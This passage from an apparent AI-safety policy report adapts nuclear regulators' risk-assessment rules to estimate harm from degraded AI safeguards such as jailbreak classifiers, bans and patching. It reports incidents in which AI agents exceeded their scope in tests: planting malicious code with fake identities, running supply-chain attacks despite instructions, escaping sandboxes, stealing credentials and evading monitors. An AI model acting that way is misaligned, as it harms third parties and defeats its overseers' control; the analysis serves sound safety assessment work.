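Account bans need a separate test because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses, which makes the results erratic. In the main evaluation, the developer therefore leaves the accounts open, tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty for each ban. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts estimate the time for methods that would be illegal to try. If a tester works for 10 hours and triggers three bans,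 and a new account takes 8 hours, the developer records 34 hours on the curve.

The test also has to be adjusted to account for patching. The hypothetical developer retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A real attacker might be able to use only a few answers a day, so an update could arrive before a jailbreak had helped much. But a tester could use the same jailbreak to finish the whole set of requests in an afternoon. The developer therefore updates the test system every 24 hours or after three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first.

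Finally, the developer combines the individual curves into one distribution of the time needed for each number of requests and extrapolates it beyond the range the testers covered. An uplift model can then convert this distribution into expected harm.

### Testing both configurations

To rate a finding, an analyst would run this evaluation on the intact configuration and again on the degraded one. The loss of protection is the fall in the time needed for a given number of requests:

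Loss(r) = E intact(r) − E degraded(r)

The analyst can then estimate s, the share of attackers who get past the safeguard, as the share who would persist for at least that long. Multiplying the change in s by the uplift u gives the change in p.

The two runs should use the same model, requests and grading rules, and differ only in the fault. Using the same testers for both would distort the comparison. Clymer and colleagues point out that testers who see a request again may already know the answer, and someone who had spent weeks on the intact safeguard would also bring working jailbreaks to the degraded one. Randomly assigning each tester to one of the two configurations is safer.

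In the original design, Clymer and colleagues deliberately use testers who are more skilled than the expected attackers, because they want an upper limit on a model's risk. But when the test compares an intact safeguard with a degraded one, skilled testers can make the loss look too small. Suppose novices would need 100 hours to get past the intact safeguard and 1 hour to get past the degraded one, while experts would need 10 hours and half an hour. A test with experts would put the loss at 9.5 hours instead of 99. The NRC's preference for realistic over pessimistic assumptions suits a paired test better, so the testers should resemble the likely attackers as closely as possible.

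The intact run takes longer because a good safeguard can take weeks to defeat. If no tester succeeds in the time allowed, the analyst has only a minimum for E intact, and therefore for the loss. Stopping early can also mislead the analyst. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. They first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but after further analysis they combined them with another type of attack and succeeded about half the time.

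### Total loss, partial loss and loss of coverage

A classifier can be switched off, miss more attacks than it used to, or work normally on only part of the traffic. Extending the invented case shows how much these faults can differ. An attacker needs ten answers, and each try takes six minutes. The intact classifier misses 1% of tries at random, so each answer takes 100 tries on average and all ten take 100 hours. Every serious attacker would spend an hour on this, 75% would spend five hours, 30% would spend 25 and 5% would spend 100. The example leaves out bans and other safeguards, and every attacker in it needs the average time. The uplift is 2 in 1,000, as before.

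| State of the classifier | Time for ten answers | Attackers who get past | Added successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, misses 1% | 100 hours | 5% | none |
| Switched off | 1 hour | 100% | 1.9 |
| Misses 4% | 25 hours | 30% | 0.5 |
| Does not cover one product, which 20% of attackers use | 1 hour on that product, 100 hours elsewhere | 24% | 0.38 |
| Skips 20% of all requests at random | about 5 hours | 75% | 1.4 |

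Total loss is the easiest state to test, because the analyst only has to switch off the classifier. But other safeguards may still be working. When Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden failure of the safeguards, they assume the worst case, in which the model behaves as if it had no safeguards. If the model's refusal training still stopped 20% of attackers, the lapse in the table would add 1.5 successes per 1,000 attempts instead of 1.9.

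A partial loss of protection is easy to underestimate. When a classifier's miss rate rises from 1% to 4%, it still blocks 96% of attempts, but the attacker's work falls by three quarters.

When a classifier loses coverage, the added risk depends on which traffic goes unmonitored as well as how much. In both of the last two rows the classifier misses a fifth of the traffic, but the second fault adds almost four times as much risk as the first. Its gap is random, so anyone can get through by asking about five times, while the first fault affects only one product and attackers elsewhere still face a working classifier. The first fault would become nearly as bad as a total loss if attackers found out which product was unmonitored and moved to it. An analyst therefore needs to know how the system routes requests and whether outsiders could have noticed the gap.

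A lapse in patching weakens the safeguard gradually. If the daily updates stop, the safeguard is still at full strength on the first day. Three weeks later, attackers may have several published jailbreaks that the updates would normally have blocked. A test that covers only the first day would find no loss, so the degraded run has to include the jailbreaks that accumulated during the lapse.

If the banning system fails, the analyst can use the separate ban test to estimate the lost protection without repeating the main evaluation. For the tester with 10 hours of work and three bans, the analyst would subtract the 24 hours spent on new accounts. The true loss would probably be somewhat larger, because people who don't have to fear a ban can try things they would otherwise avoid.

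### Why a block rate is a poor substitute

Developers often report the share of harmful requests that a model or classifier blocks in a fixed set of tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a real improvement, but Astra would not necessarily stop 91.5% of attackers.

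Attackers can try more than once. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of getting at least one answer would be 59% within ten tries and 99% within fifty. In practice the tries are not independent. The same wording may fail every time, an attacker may learn from each refusal, or the developer may ban the account after three refusals. The block rate does not measure these effects, so an analyst cannot convert it into hours of effort.

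Two classifiers with the same block rate can also offer very different protection. Suppose each blocks 99% of a test set. The first makes scattered mistakes, so an attacker has to start again for every answer. The second fails whenever a request has a particular form. An attacker might search for 20 hours before finding that form, but could then get all ten answers in an hour. This is called a universal jailbreak because it works for any question. Once somebody publishes it, the next attacker can skip the 20-hour search.

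Tests of the monitors that watch AI agents have a similar weakness. In a case study published in November 2026, AISI found that the choice of attack policy, which determines how the test's attacker behaves, can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable.

Fixed tests are still an easy way to notice a fault. OpenAI reruns the jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that its safeguards still cover them. If a classifier that blocked 99% of a test set on Monday blocks 80% on Tuesday, something has broken, and the developer can begin a fuller evaluation.

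### Results with the safeguards switched off

AISI has published at least one result in units of effort. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release from the UK's science and technology ministry (DSIT), reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes for one generation of models to several hours for the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. The testers could still bypass every system in some way. The figure compares successive generations, so it does not measure the protection lost to a fault. It would approximate that loss if a faulty update had restored the previous generation's safeguards, but the models may differ as well.

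Most of AISI's widely reported results from 2026 come from tests without the developers' classifiers. In July, AISI ran seven models as agents on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The models had internet access, and AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread over 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

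Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs contained an unsanctioned action, as did one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. The incident report has no matching runs with the classifiers on, so these rates apply only to the degraded state. The test conditions also contributed to the rates, because in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. OpenAI notes that the prompt named several systems as out of bounds but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

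In September, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for the same type of behaviour in a full simulation, where nothing it did could reach a real system. AISI turned the classifiers off to measure what the model attempts "with no interventions", according to its report *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people use. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

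AISI does not appear to have published a rate for Astra with the classifiers on. Switching them off would add 28.2 percentage points if that rate were 1%, but only 4.2 points if it were 25%, in which case the classifiers would provide little protection in this situation. The gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol does not measure the classifiers' effect, because both models were unprotected.

A paired test would have to keep the instructions identical as well. When AISI rewrote the prompt to state that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still completed attacks on simulated internet targets, but only occasionally. AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results, since a model may behave differently if it notices that it is in a simulation. Such awareness would affect both halves of a paired test, though perhaps not equally.

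A December 2026 result is reported in hours, but the hours measure how long AI models took to take over a simulated company network, not how much protection a safeguard lost. AISI built the network, called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no planted route in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives median times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. A configuration error had given the models more initial access than AISI intended, and there was no security team to respond.

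Those hours are the model's working time with its safeguards disabled. They are relevant to the uplift u because they indicate what an attacker could gain if the safeguards were lost completely, but they do not measure how long a person would need to get past OpenAI's safeguards before the model would attempt such an attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on, as in public use.

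Evaluators have good reason to test with the classifiers off, because they want to know the most that a model can do. A second set of runs with the classifiers on would let them measure the lost protection too, but rare behaviour would require more runs. Suppose AISI had repeated the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs with classifiers on and seen no unsanctioned actions. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still have been as high as about 8%, which is above the 1 in 35 seen without them. The July runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

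Some tests could measure what happens both with and without the safeguards in a single run. OpenAI gave its models very hard tasks to test whether they would try to break into surrounding systems, and kept the safeguards in "observation-only mode", in which the safeguards do not intervene. GPT-5.6 Sol made such attempts in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. These results show what would happen without the safeguards. If the safeguards also logged which attempts they would have stopped, the logs could be used to estimate what would happen with the safeguards intact. OpenAI published how often the models made attempts, but not how many the safeguards would have stopped. That count would tend to overstate the protection, because a model that is stopped once may try another way.

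Astra's result of zero observed failures also needs careful interpretation. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Reconstructing the safeguard after a repair

By the time an assessor examines a finding, the developer will usually have repaired the safeguard. The degraded version then exists only in old files and settings, if the developer kept them. To rebuild it, an analyst would need the model version then in use, the classifiers with their blocking thresholds, the rules that decided which requests the classifiers screened, and the rules for banning accounts. A developer that updates its safeguards daily would have to archive each day's version. The rebuilt system should run in isolation, because reopening a known weakness to the public would add risk.

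OpenAI ran a retrospective test of this kind after the breach of Hugging Face. It tested the production safeguards it had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. *Path to Astra* reports this conclusion without a pass rate or a description of the test, so outsiders cannot use it to calculate how much protection was lost.

Testers also have to attack the old system with methods that were available during the lapse. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a lapse ended in January and the tests took place in March, using this technique could make the intact safeguard look weaker than it was, which would understate the loss. An archive of dated jailbreaks would help, but testers cannot forget what they have learned since, so the problem grows the longer they wait.

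If the developer still has the conversations from the lapse, it can run them through the repaired classifier and count how many it would have blocked. This count uses real requests, but it exaggerates the loss. While the classifier was off, attackers had no reason to disguise their requests, and a working classifier would catch most undisguised ones. If the classifier had been on, some of these attackers would have rephrased their requests until they got through.

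Some faults are hard to reproduce. For example, a classifier that failed only under heavy traffic might work normally in a quiet test environment. The analyst can still bound the loss by testing the system with the classifier fully working and fully off. In the invented case, this would put the added risk between zero and 1.9 successes per 1,000 attempts. Records of how many requests went through unscreened could narrow the range, provided the analyst also knows whether attackers could find the gap deliberately or only ran into it by chance.

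## Establishing how long the safeguard was degraded

After estimating how much protection the safeguard lost, the analyst works out how long the loss lasted. This exposure time is T in the formula for incremental risk, and doubling it doubles the expected harm. The dates are often uncertain, because a safeguard can stop working weeks before anybody notices. The NRC has the same difficulty with standby equipment, which operators run only occasionally, and it has rules for estimating when a fault began and ended.

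The dates in an incident report may not show how long a safeguard was degraded. The NRC warns that exposure time can differ from the period relevant to reporting a fault, and from the period in which a component counts as inoperable under the plant's technical specifications. Similarly, the date a developer discloses a lapse in an AI safeguard is a poor guide to when the lapse started or ended.

### The NRC's rules for dating a fault

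The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the handbook its risk analysts use, defines t as the time between a component's last successful operation and either its failure or the discovery of the fault. The last successful operation can be a scheduled test or a real demand. The analyst then chooses between two formulas:

Exposure time = t + repair time

Exposure time = t/2 + repair time

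The full interval applies if the component failed during or just after its last successful operation, for instance because somebody shut it down incorrectly after a test. It also applies if the investigation has not found the cause. Half the interval applies to failures that could have begun at any time since the last successful operation, such as failures from corrosion. If every starting date in the interval is equally likely, the average duration is half the interval.

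Halving is only for hard failures, in which the component would not have worked at all. A latent condition makes a component more likely to fail without disabling it. The analyst models this by raising the component's failure probability. The NRC does not also allow halving, because it considers that the raised probability already covers the uncertainty about how the fault developed.

For equipment that wears only while it is running, exposure starts when the component could no longer have run for the 24 hours that the risk model usually requires. If a machine runs for four hours in each monthly test and breaks down at the end of September, its exposure time is six months, even though it passed its tests from April to August. A short test of an AI classifier could mislead an analyst in the same way if the fault appears only in long conversations.

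The NRC sets the exposure time at 24 hours for a component that normally runs continuously, such as a service water pump, presumably because operators would notice the failure at once. A classifier also runs continuously, but it can fail without anyone noticing, so the rules for standby equipment suit it better.

The NRC usually caps exposure at one year, even if a design error has existed since the plant was built, and treats any longer duration as a qualitative factor. A cap makes sense for ΔCDF, which weights the increase by the fraction of a year that the fault lasted. The formula for incremental risk needs no cap because it adds up expected harm over the whole lapse. If an AI regulator adopted a yearly scale, it would have to decide how to treat lapses longer than a year.

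### Dating a broken classifier

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1 March and it works. On 30 April an engineer finds that it is not blocking anything. The developer repairs it, and it passes a test on 4 May. The interval t is 60 days and the repair took four, so the exposure time is 64 days under the full rule and 34 under the half rule. The table applies both exposure times to the earlier case, with 20 serious attempts a year and 1.9 added successes per 1,000 attempts.

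| Basis for the starting date | Exposure time | Expected successful attacks added |
|---|---|---|
| Full interval from 1 March | 64 days | 0.0067 |
| Half interval | 34 days | 0.0035 |
| Change log showing a faulty update on 22 March | 43 days | 0.0045 |

The half rule should be about right on average over many findings, but it can be far off for any one finding. Here the classifier could have been down for between four and 64 days. If nobody can explain the failure, the NRC's rules call for using the full interval, which gives the developer a reason to investigate.

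Frequent testing also limits the exposure time. If the developer had tested the classifier every week, t could not have exceeded seven days, and the total exposure would have been at most 11 days. A nuclear plant's technical specifications set its test schedule, but an AI developer may be free to choose how often it tests. Its exposure times will then depend partly on its own diligence. This seems fair, because a developer that rarely checks a safeguard also leaves the public exposed for longer when the safeguard fails.

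Logs of ordinary use can support a later start date for the degraded period than the last test does. If they show that the classifier blocked a dangerous request on 20 March, it had not failed completely by then, though it may already have had a partial fault.

### When a change log settles the date

Software faults often begin with a recorded change. If the log shows that a faulty update went live on 22 March, and tests confirm that it disabled the classifier, the analyst can count the 43 days to 4 May without using either rule. If the log instead shows that the update reached 10% of accounts on 22 March and the rest a week later, the lapse was equivalent to 36.7 days of full exposure, provided that attackers were spread evenly across the accounts.

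When an operator takes a component out of service for maintenance and does not restore it properly, the NRC includes the maintenance period in the exposure time. Under the same rule, if an engineer switched off a classifier for an update and forgot to switch it back on, exposure would begin when the engineer switched it off, even though the first hour or so of the outage was intentional.

Repairs can also happen by accident. If a routine update on 10 April had restored the classifier and the developer had discovered the old fault only later, exposure would still have ended on 10 April. The NRC similarly ends the interval t when a crew starts work that changes the component, even if the crew does not yet know about the fault. Developers that update their safeguards daily could easily repair a fault without noticing.

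Change logs do not show when a safeguard became degraded if the cause lies outside the developer's systems. A new jailbreak may weaken a classifier that nobody has altered. If the developer had promised to fix reported jailbreaks within a set time, the analyst would work out the starting date from the date of the report and that time limit.

### A raised miss rate

A classifier that starts to miss 4% of attacks instead of 1% resembles the NRC's latent condition. It still works most of the time, and the analyst models the fault by raising the classifier's failure probability. Under the NRC's rule, the analyst would use all 64 days if the last good test was on 1 March. In the earlier example, this fault added 0.5 successes per 1,000 attempts, so over 64 days it would add about 0.0018 expected successful attacks.

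The NRC's reason for not halving fits some classifier faults better than others. If the 4% miss rate is an average for the whole interval, it already allows for the days when the classifier worked better, and halving would discount those days twice. But if testers measured 4% only at the end, after a sudden change on an unknown date, using that figure for the full 64 days assumes that the fault was present from the start. If the classifier deteriorated gradually, its miss rate would also have been below 4% for most of the interval. Testers could settle the matter by measuring the miss rate of archived versions from several dates. Without archived versions, the analyst could report the result for the full interval and show how much a later start date would change it.

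### When the repair counts as complete

The NRC treats a component as back in service once it passes a test showing it can perform its safety function. If the developer had switched the classifier back on by 2 May but tested it only on 4 May, the last two days would still count as degraded time. The test should also cover the kind of request that had been getting through, since a classifier can be running and still miss such requests.

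Repair time does not count if the reactor is shut down and the fault matters only when the reactor is producing power. A developer that withdrew its model on 30 April and brought it back with a working classifier on 4 May would have an exposure time of 60 days, or 30 under the half rule. The NRC's analysts may also leave out the time spent on a long repair that involves design and construction work if the operator immediately took other precautions, such as posting a fire watch while it rebuilt a fire wall. A developer's equivalent precaution might be to block every question about a dangerous subject until its classifier worked again. If the repair took only days, it would be more accurate to count those days and enter the smaller loss of protection for them.

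A repair may also fail. If the classifier broke again a week later because of the same deficiency, the analyst would add the two periods together. A second fault with a different cause would need its own assessment.

### Why equal periods can carry different risk

The formula multiplies T by a constant rate of attempts and a constant loss of protection, so every day of a lapse adds the same risk. That assumption is reasonable for a classifier that is completely off, because from the first day anyone who asks gets an answer. It is less reasonable for a weakness that attackers have to find.

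The fault that left one product without a classifier is an example. It added 0.38 successes per 1,000 attempts at first, and would add 1.9 once every attacker had moved to that product. Suppose that knowledge of the gap spreads at a steady pace over 60 days. On day d, the number of successes added per 1,000 attempts is then

0.38 + 1.52 × d/60

With 20 attempts a year, the risk builds up as follows.

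| Day of the lapse | Successes added per 1,000 attempts on that day | Expected successful attacks added so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.76 | 0.0005 |
| 30 | 1.14 | 0.0012 |
| 45 | 1.52 | 0.0023 |
| 60 | 1.90 | 0.0037 |

The first 30 days add about 0.0012 expected successes and the next 30 add about 0.0025. An analyst who measured the loss on the last day and applied it to the whole period would get 0.0062, which is two thirds too high. An analyst who used the loss on the first day would get a third of the correct figure.

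A rising curve also makes the half rule underestimate the risk. If this fault could have begun on any day in a 60-day interval, the average risk over all possible starting dates is about 0.0015 expected successes, before counting the repair. Assuming it lasted exactly 30 days gives 0.0012. The average is higher because long lapses raise it more than short ones lower it.

It is hard to know how quickly attackers find a real weakness. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, tested four public AI platforms in spring 2026. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that investigators obtained usable information for planning an attack from each platform in less than 12 hours of testing, despite refusals and account suspensions. The GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance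 and that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Even so, the tests make it risky to assume that attackers would need weeks to find a gap in a degraded safeguard.

Attempts already in progress when the lapse begins can also add to the risk. With 20 attempts a year, about 3.5 start during a 64-day lapse. If each attempt lasts 30 days, about 5.2 are in progress at some point during the lapse. The lower figure is correct if each attacker consults the model at a single moment, or if the attacker's benefit is proportional to how long the attempt overlaps with the lapse. If attackers keep returning to the model and a single hour without the classifier gives them all they need, the higher figure is closer.

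### The one-month response period

Clymer and colleagues present a safety case, which is a structured argument that a model's risk stays below a stated threshold. Their hypothetical developer has one month to correct a deployment, by improving the safeguards or restricting access to the model, after an evaluation predicts that the risk will exceed the threshold. They describe the one-month period as arbitrary, a stand-in for however long a real developer would conservatively expect to need.

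In simulations of many deployments, novice attackers began attempts at different times and a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated the safeguards. Annual risk rose after the jailbreak appeared and then levelled off. With the example inputs, risk took three months to cross the threshold, so one month was short enough to stay below it. The delay arises because a novice's chance of success grows with the time spent on an attempt.

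The simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not change the number or spacing of attempts. If news of the jailbreak attracted more attackers, the risk could cross the threshold sooner. Clymer and colleagues also say that a month would be too slow if the model could help someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats as an open question.

Exposure time starts when the safeguard fails, which can be before the developer recognises the problem and its month to respond begins. In the dating example, the repair took four days, but the classifier may have been off for 60 days before that. If the developer had used its full month to respond, the lapse could have lasted 90 days, about as long as the delay in the simulation. The developer in the simulation tries to avoid this by testing its safeguards continuously while the model is in use.

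The response period also adds risk. Crossing the threshold means the risk per year is too high, but the risk begins to rise as soon as the safeguards fail. For a finding, the analyst should count the added risk from the day the safeguards failed, even if the developer met its deadline.

### Harm after the repair

Repairing a generator restores the protection it provided, but after a classifier is repaired, users still have the answers it let through, even if the jailbreak they used no longer works. Someone who obtained instructions in April could use them in July, so part of the harm from a lapse may occur long after T has ended.

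The same is true of access to computers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get into more of its infrastructure. Even after the package was removed, the stolen credentials would work until the company replaced them.

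T should end when the safeguard passes its test, and H should include all the harm that follows from attempts made during the lapse, whenever it occurs. Extending T until the last credential has been replaced or the last stolen answer has lost its value would exaggerate the risk, because the formula would then count new attempts against a safeguard that was working again. In an early assessment, the analyst will have to estimate some of the later harm in advance. The analyst should also report whether the developer has dealt with the leaked information, for example by warning the owners of stolen credentials, because this affects H.

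### The dates in Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

The PyPI upload was one of several intrusions during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into real systems.

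The safeguard that failed was the test environment's isolation from the internet. The missing classifiers were not the degraded condition, because Anthropic had deliberately run the models without the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public products.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into real systems |
| April | Earliest incidents in Anthropic's July report |
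| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke out of a test environment |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins a review of its own tests and stops all cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its report |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |

Anthropic learned of the intrusions only because another company's disclosure prompted it to look. The two affected organisations it could reach before publishing had not noticed anything. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of transcripts from environments that also had internet access. It found these in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. It then screened about 481 million transcripts, examined the 9.2 million that were flagged,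 and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

The January incident roughly doubles the known period. Assuming the connection stayed open until Anthropic stopped its tests on 23 July, the July report implied an exposure of 84 to 113 days, depending on when in April the first incident happened. Counting from January gives 173 to 203 days. The exposure from Anthropic's own tests ended on 23 July whether or not Irregular had finished its repair, because an environment with no model running adds no risk, much like a reactor that has shut down.

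The starting date is less certain. An incident shows that the connection was open on that day, but it may have been open earlier without a model using it. To apply the NRC's full rule, an analyst would need the last date someone verified that the environment was sealed. The July report gives neither that date nor the date of the misconfiguration. Records from Anthropic or Irregular might contain both dates.

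It is also unclear whether this was one continuous fault. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario and reports that the company resolved it before the disclosure of 30 July. But Anthropic's July report describes a different fictional scenario for each of the first three incidents. If all three depended on one faulty setting, the exposure is a single period. If each environment had its own fault, the analyst would need dates for each and could add the periods only if the same deficiency had caused them all.

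Even continuous monitoring might not have caught every incident. Anthropic later took the transcripts of the first three incidents and tested new monitors that review a model's written reasoning after a run. These would have missed the PyPI upload, because the model's reasoning led them to classify its environment as simulated. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour, which would shorten the exposure if a similar fault recurred.

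Some alleged lapses have no public dates. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a claim by the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that AI companies have many times not deployed safeguards for internal use of their models. A safeguard that was never in place has no last successful test to count from. If the developer had committed to the safeguard, exposure would begin when the commitment took effect or when staff first used the model without it, whichever came later. An assessor would probably need the company's internal records to establish either date.

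## Accounting for the scale of deployment

After dating a lapse, an analyst determines how much the model was used while the safeguard was down. The formula for incremental risk accounts for this with A, the number of serious attempts per year. A has stayed at 20 in the examples so far, but for a widely used model it can change during the lapse.

### Why calendar time is enough for a reactor

A reactor's risk model counts initiating events per year of operation. The invented plant loses outside power 0.02 times a year whether it supplies one town or ten, so a tenth of a year with a broken generator always carries about the same risk.

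Use of an AI model can grow considerably in a few weeks. The journalist Kantrowitz reports in *OpenAI* that ChatGPT went from 1 billion to 1.2 billion weekly users in 60 days. It had grown much more slowly earlier in the year, from over 900 million in February 2026 to over 1 billion at the end of August, according to a table in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). In early December, OpenAI still gave the count as over 1.2 billion. Growth this uneven is hard to extrapolate, so the analyst needs user counts from the period of the lapse.

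If serious attempts rise in line with users, from a rate of 20 a year to 24 over a 60-day lapse, the expected number of attempts is 3.6, compared with 3.3 at the starting rate. That 10% difference is small relative to the other uncertainties. The difference is larger for a new model. If the developer released the model on the first day of the lapse, and attempts climbed steadily from zero to a rate of 20 a year, the expected number would be 1.6. Using the final rate for the whole period would double the estimated risk.

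The analyst can avoid this by replacing T × A with N, the expected number of attempts during the lapse:

Incremental risk = N × (p degraded − p intact) × H

If the loss of protection also changed over time, the analyst has to multiply the two for each day before adding up the days.

### Which unit to count

Serious attempts are the right unit for attacks that take a determined person, but other harms need other units.

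| Unit | Harm it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Harm that builds up over weeks, such as a chatbot reinforcing delusions | Someone who asks one question counts as much as someone who talks to the model all day |
| Requests | Harm that a single answer can cause, such as a wrong drug dose or a scam message | The count depends on how the developer defines a request |
| Agent-hours | Harmful actions that an AI agent takes without permission | An hour of routine work counts as much as an hour on a task that tempts the agent to cheat |
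| Serious attempts | Attacks by determined people, such as building a weapon | Attempts are rare and hard to observe |

The definition of a request can change the count by a large factor. When OpenAI compared ChatGPT's search volume with Google's, Kantrowitz asked whether 20 prompts in one conversation would count as one search or as 20. Insurers have to choose a unit too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calculates expected loss as severity × probability × usage, and suggests measuring usage in API calls, which are requests that other software sends to a model, or in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. These units work for an insurer that expects many small claims, but they are of little use for estimating the risk of a rare attack, because the few answers an attacker needs are a tiny share of all traffic.

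Whatever the unit, the analyst should count only the use that the fault affected. 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for delegating work to agents, have over 35 million weekly users by OpenAI's count. A fault confined to those two products would affect about 3% as many people as one that covered all of ChatGPT. Its share of agent-hours would probably be much larger.

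In September 2026, Anthropic had roughly 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform, so a containment fault lasting one day would cover 720,000 agent-hours, the equivalent of one agent running for 82 years. But not all of those hours are equally dangerous. Anthropic's first review of its cybersecurity tests found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. If only some of the runs had an open internet connection, an analyst would need the rate among those runs, which would be higher.

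### One fault in many deployments

A single shortcoming can also affect several reactors at one site. The NRC then writes a finding for each affected unit and assesses each one separately, without adding the results together. In an example from its handbook, poor maintenance control left the same faulty relay at both units of a site. The analyst assesses the two units separately but adds the results for two periods at the second unit, a month at power with the faulty relay and a later shutdown in which that unit drew its power from the first.

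Separate assessments make sense because reactors at one site are partly independent. Each has its own core and much of its own equipment, and an unaffected unit can often provide a pump or a power supply to the other. Faults shared between units also seem fairly rare. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause failures from 1989 to 2021, the NRC found that only about 10% involved similar components at different units. Until it has better data, the NRC tells analysts to multiply its ordinary common-cause parameters by 0.1 when they apply them across units.

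For AI safeguards, a comparable factor would often be close to 1. If one classifier screens the traffic of every product built on a model, a faulty update reaches all of them at once, leaving no unaffected unit to help. The fault can also spread well beyond the developer's own products. Trout and colleagues report that over 80% of AI deployments depend on three model providers.

An AI regulator that copied the NRC's rule and rated each deployment separately would miss most of the risk. The 36.5-day lapse added 0.0038 expected successful attacks. If the developer served 10,000 businesses and the risk were spread evenly among them, each would account for fewer than 4 in 10 million, and each rating would look negligible. It would be better to add up the risk across all the deployments that one deficiency affected. The analyst can then reduce the total for customers who had not yet received the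 faulty update or who ran a working filter of their own.

### Harms that add up, and harms where one success is enough

The total harm from fraud and bad health advice grows roughly in proportion to the number of requests. If a lapse causes two extra harmful answers per million requests, 50 million requests produce about 100 of them and 100 million produce about 200. The analyst can estimate the added harm by multiplying that count by the average harm per answer, and it doesn't matter much which user received which answer.

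For some harms, such as a pandemic caused by an engineered virus, the main concern is whether anyone succeeds at all. If N people make independent attempts and each has a probability p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.002, the chance of at least one success is about 2% in ten attempts and about 86% in a thousand. When N × p is small, it almost equals this chance. At a thousand attempts, N × p is 2, which is reasonable as an expected number of successes but can't be a probability.

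For a finding, the analyst has to calculate this probability both with the safeguard intact and with it degraded. The table gives both values for the invented lapse, where p is 0.0011 with the safeguard intact and 0.003 without it.

| Attempts during the lapse | Chance of at least one success, intact | Chance of at least one success, degraded | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 3% | 2 |
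| 100 | 10% | 26% | 16 |
| 1,000 | 67% | 95% | 28 |
| 5,000 | 99.6% | nearly 100% | 0.4 |

In the last row, the lapse adds little to the probability of a catastrophe because one was nearly certain even with the safeguard working. An assessor who rated only the increase would give a low rating to the most dangerous situation in the table. If each success would cause a separate disaster, the expected number of successes is a better measure, and it keeps rising with N.

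Real attempts vary in their chance of success. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the general form of the formula, which multiplies each request's chance of not producing a harmful answer and subtracts the product from 1. Much of the risk often comes from a few requests that are unusually likely to produce a harmful answer. A test with a few hundred requests can easily miss them, but a deployed model may receive billions of requests a day.

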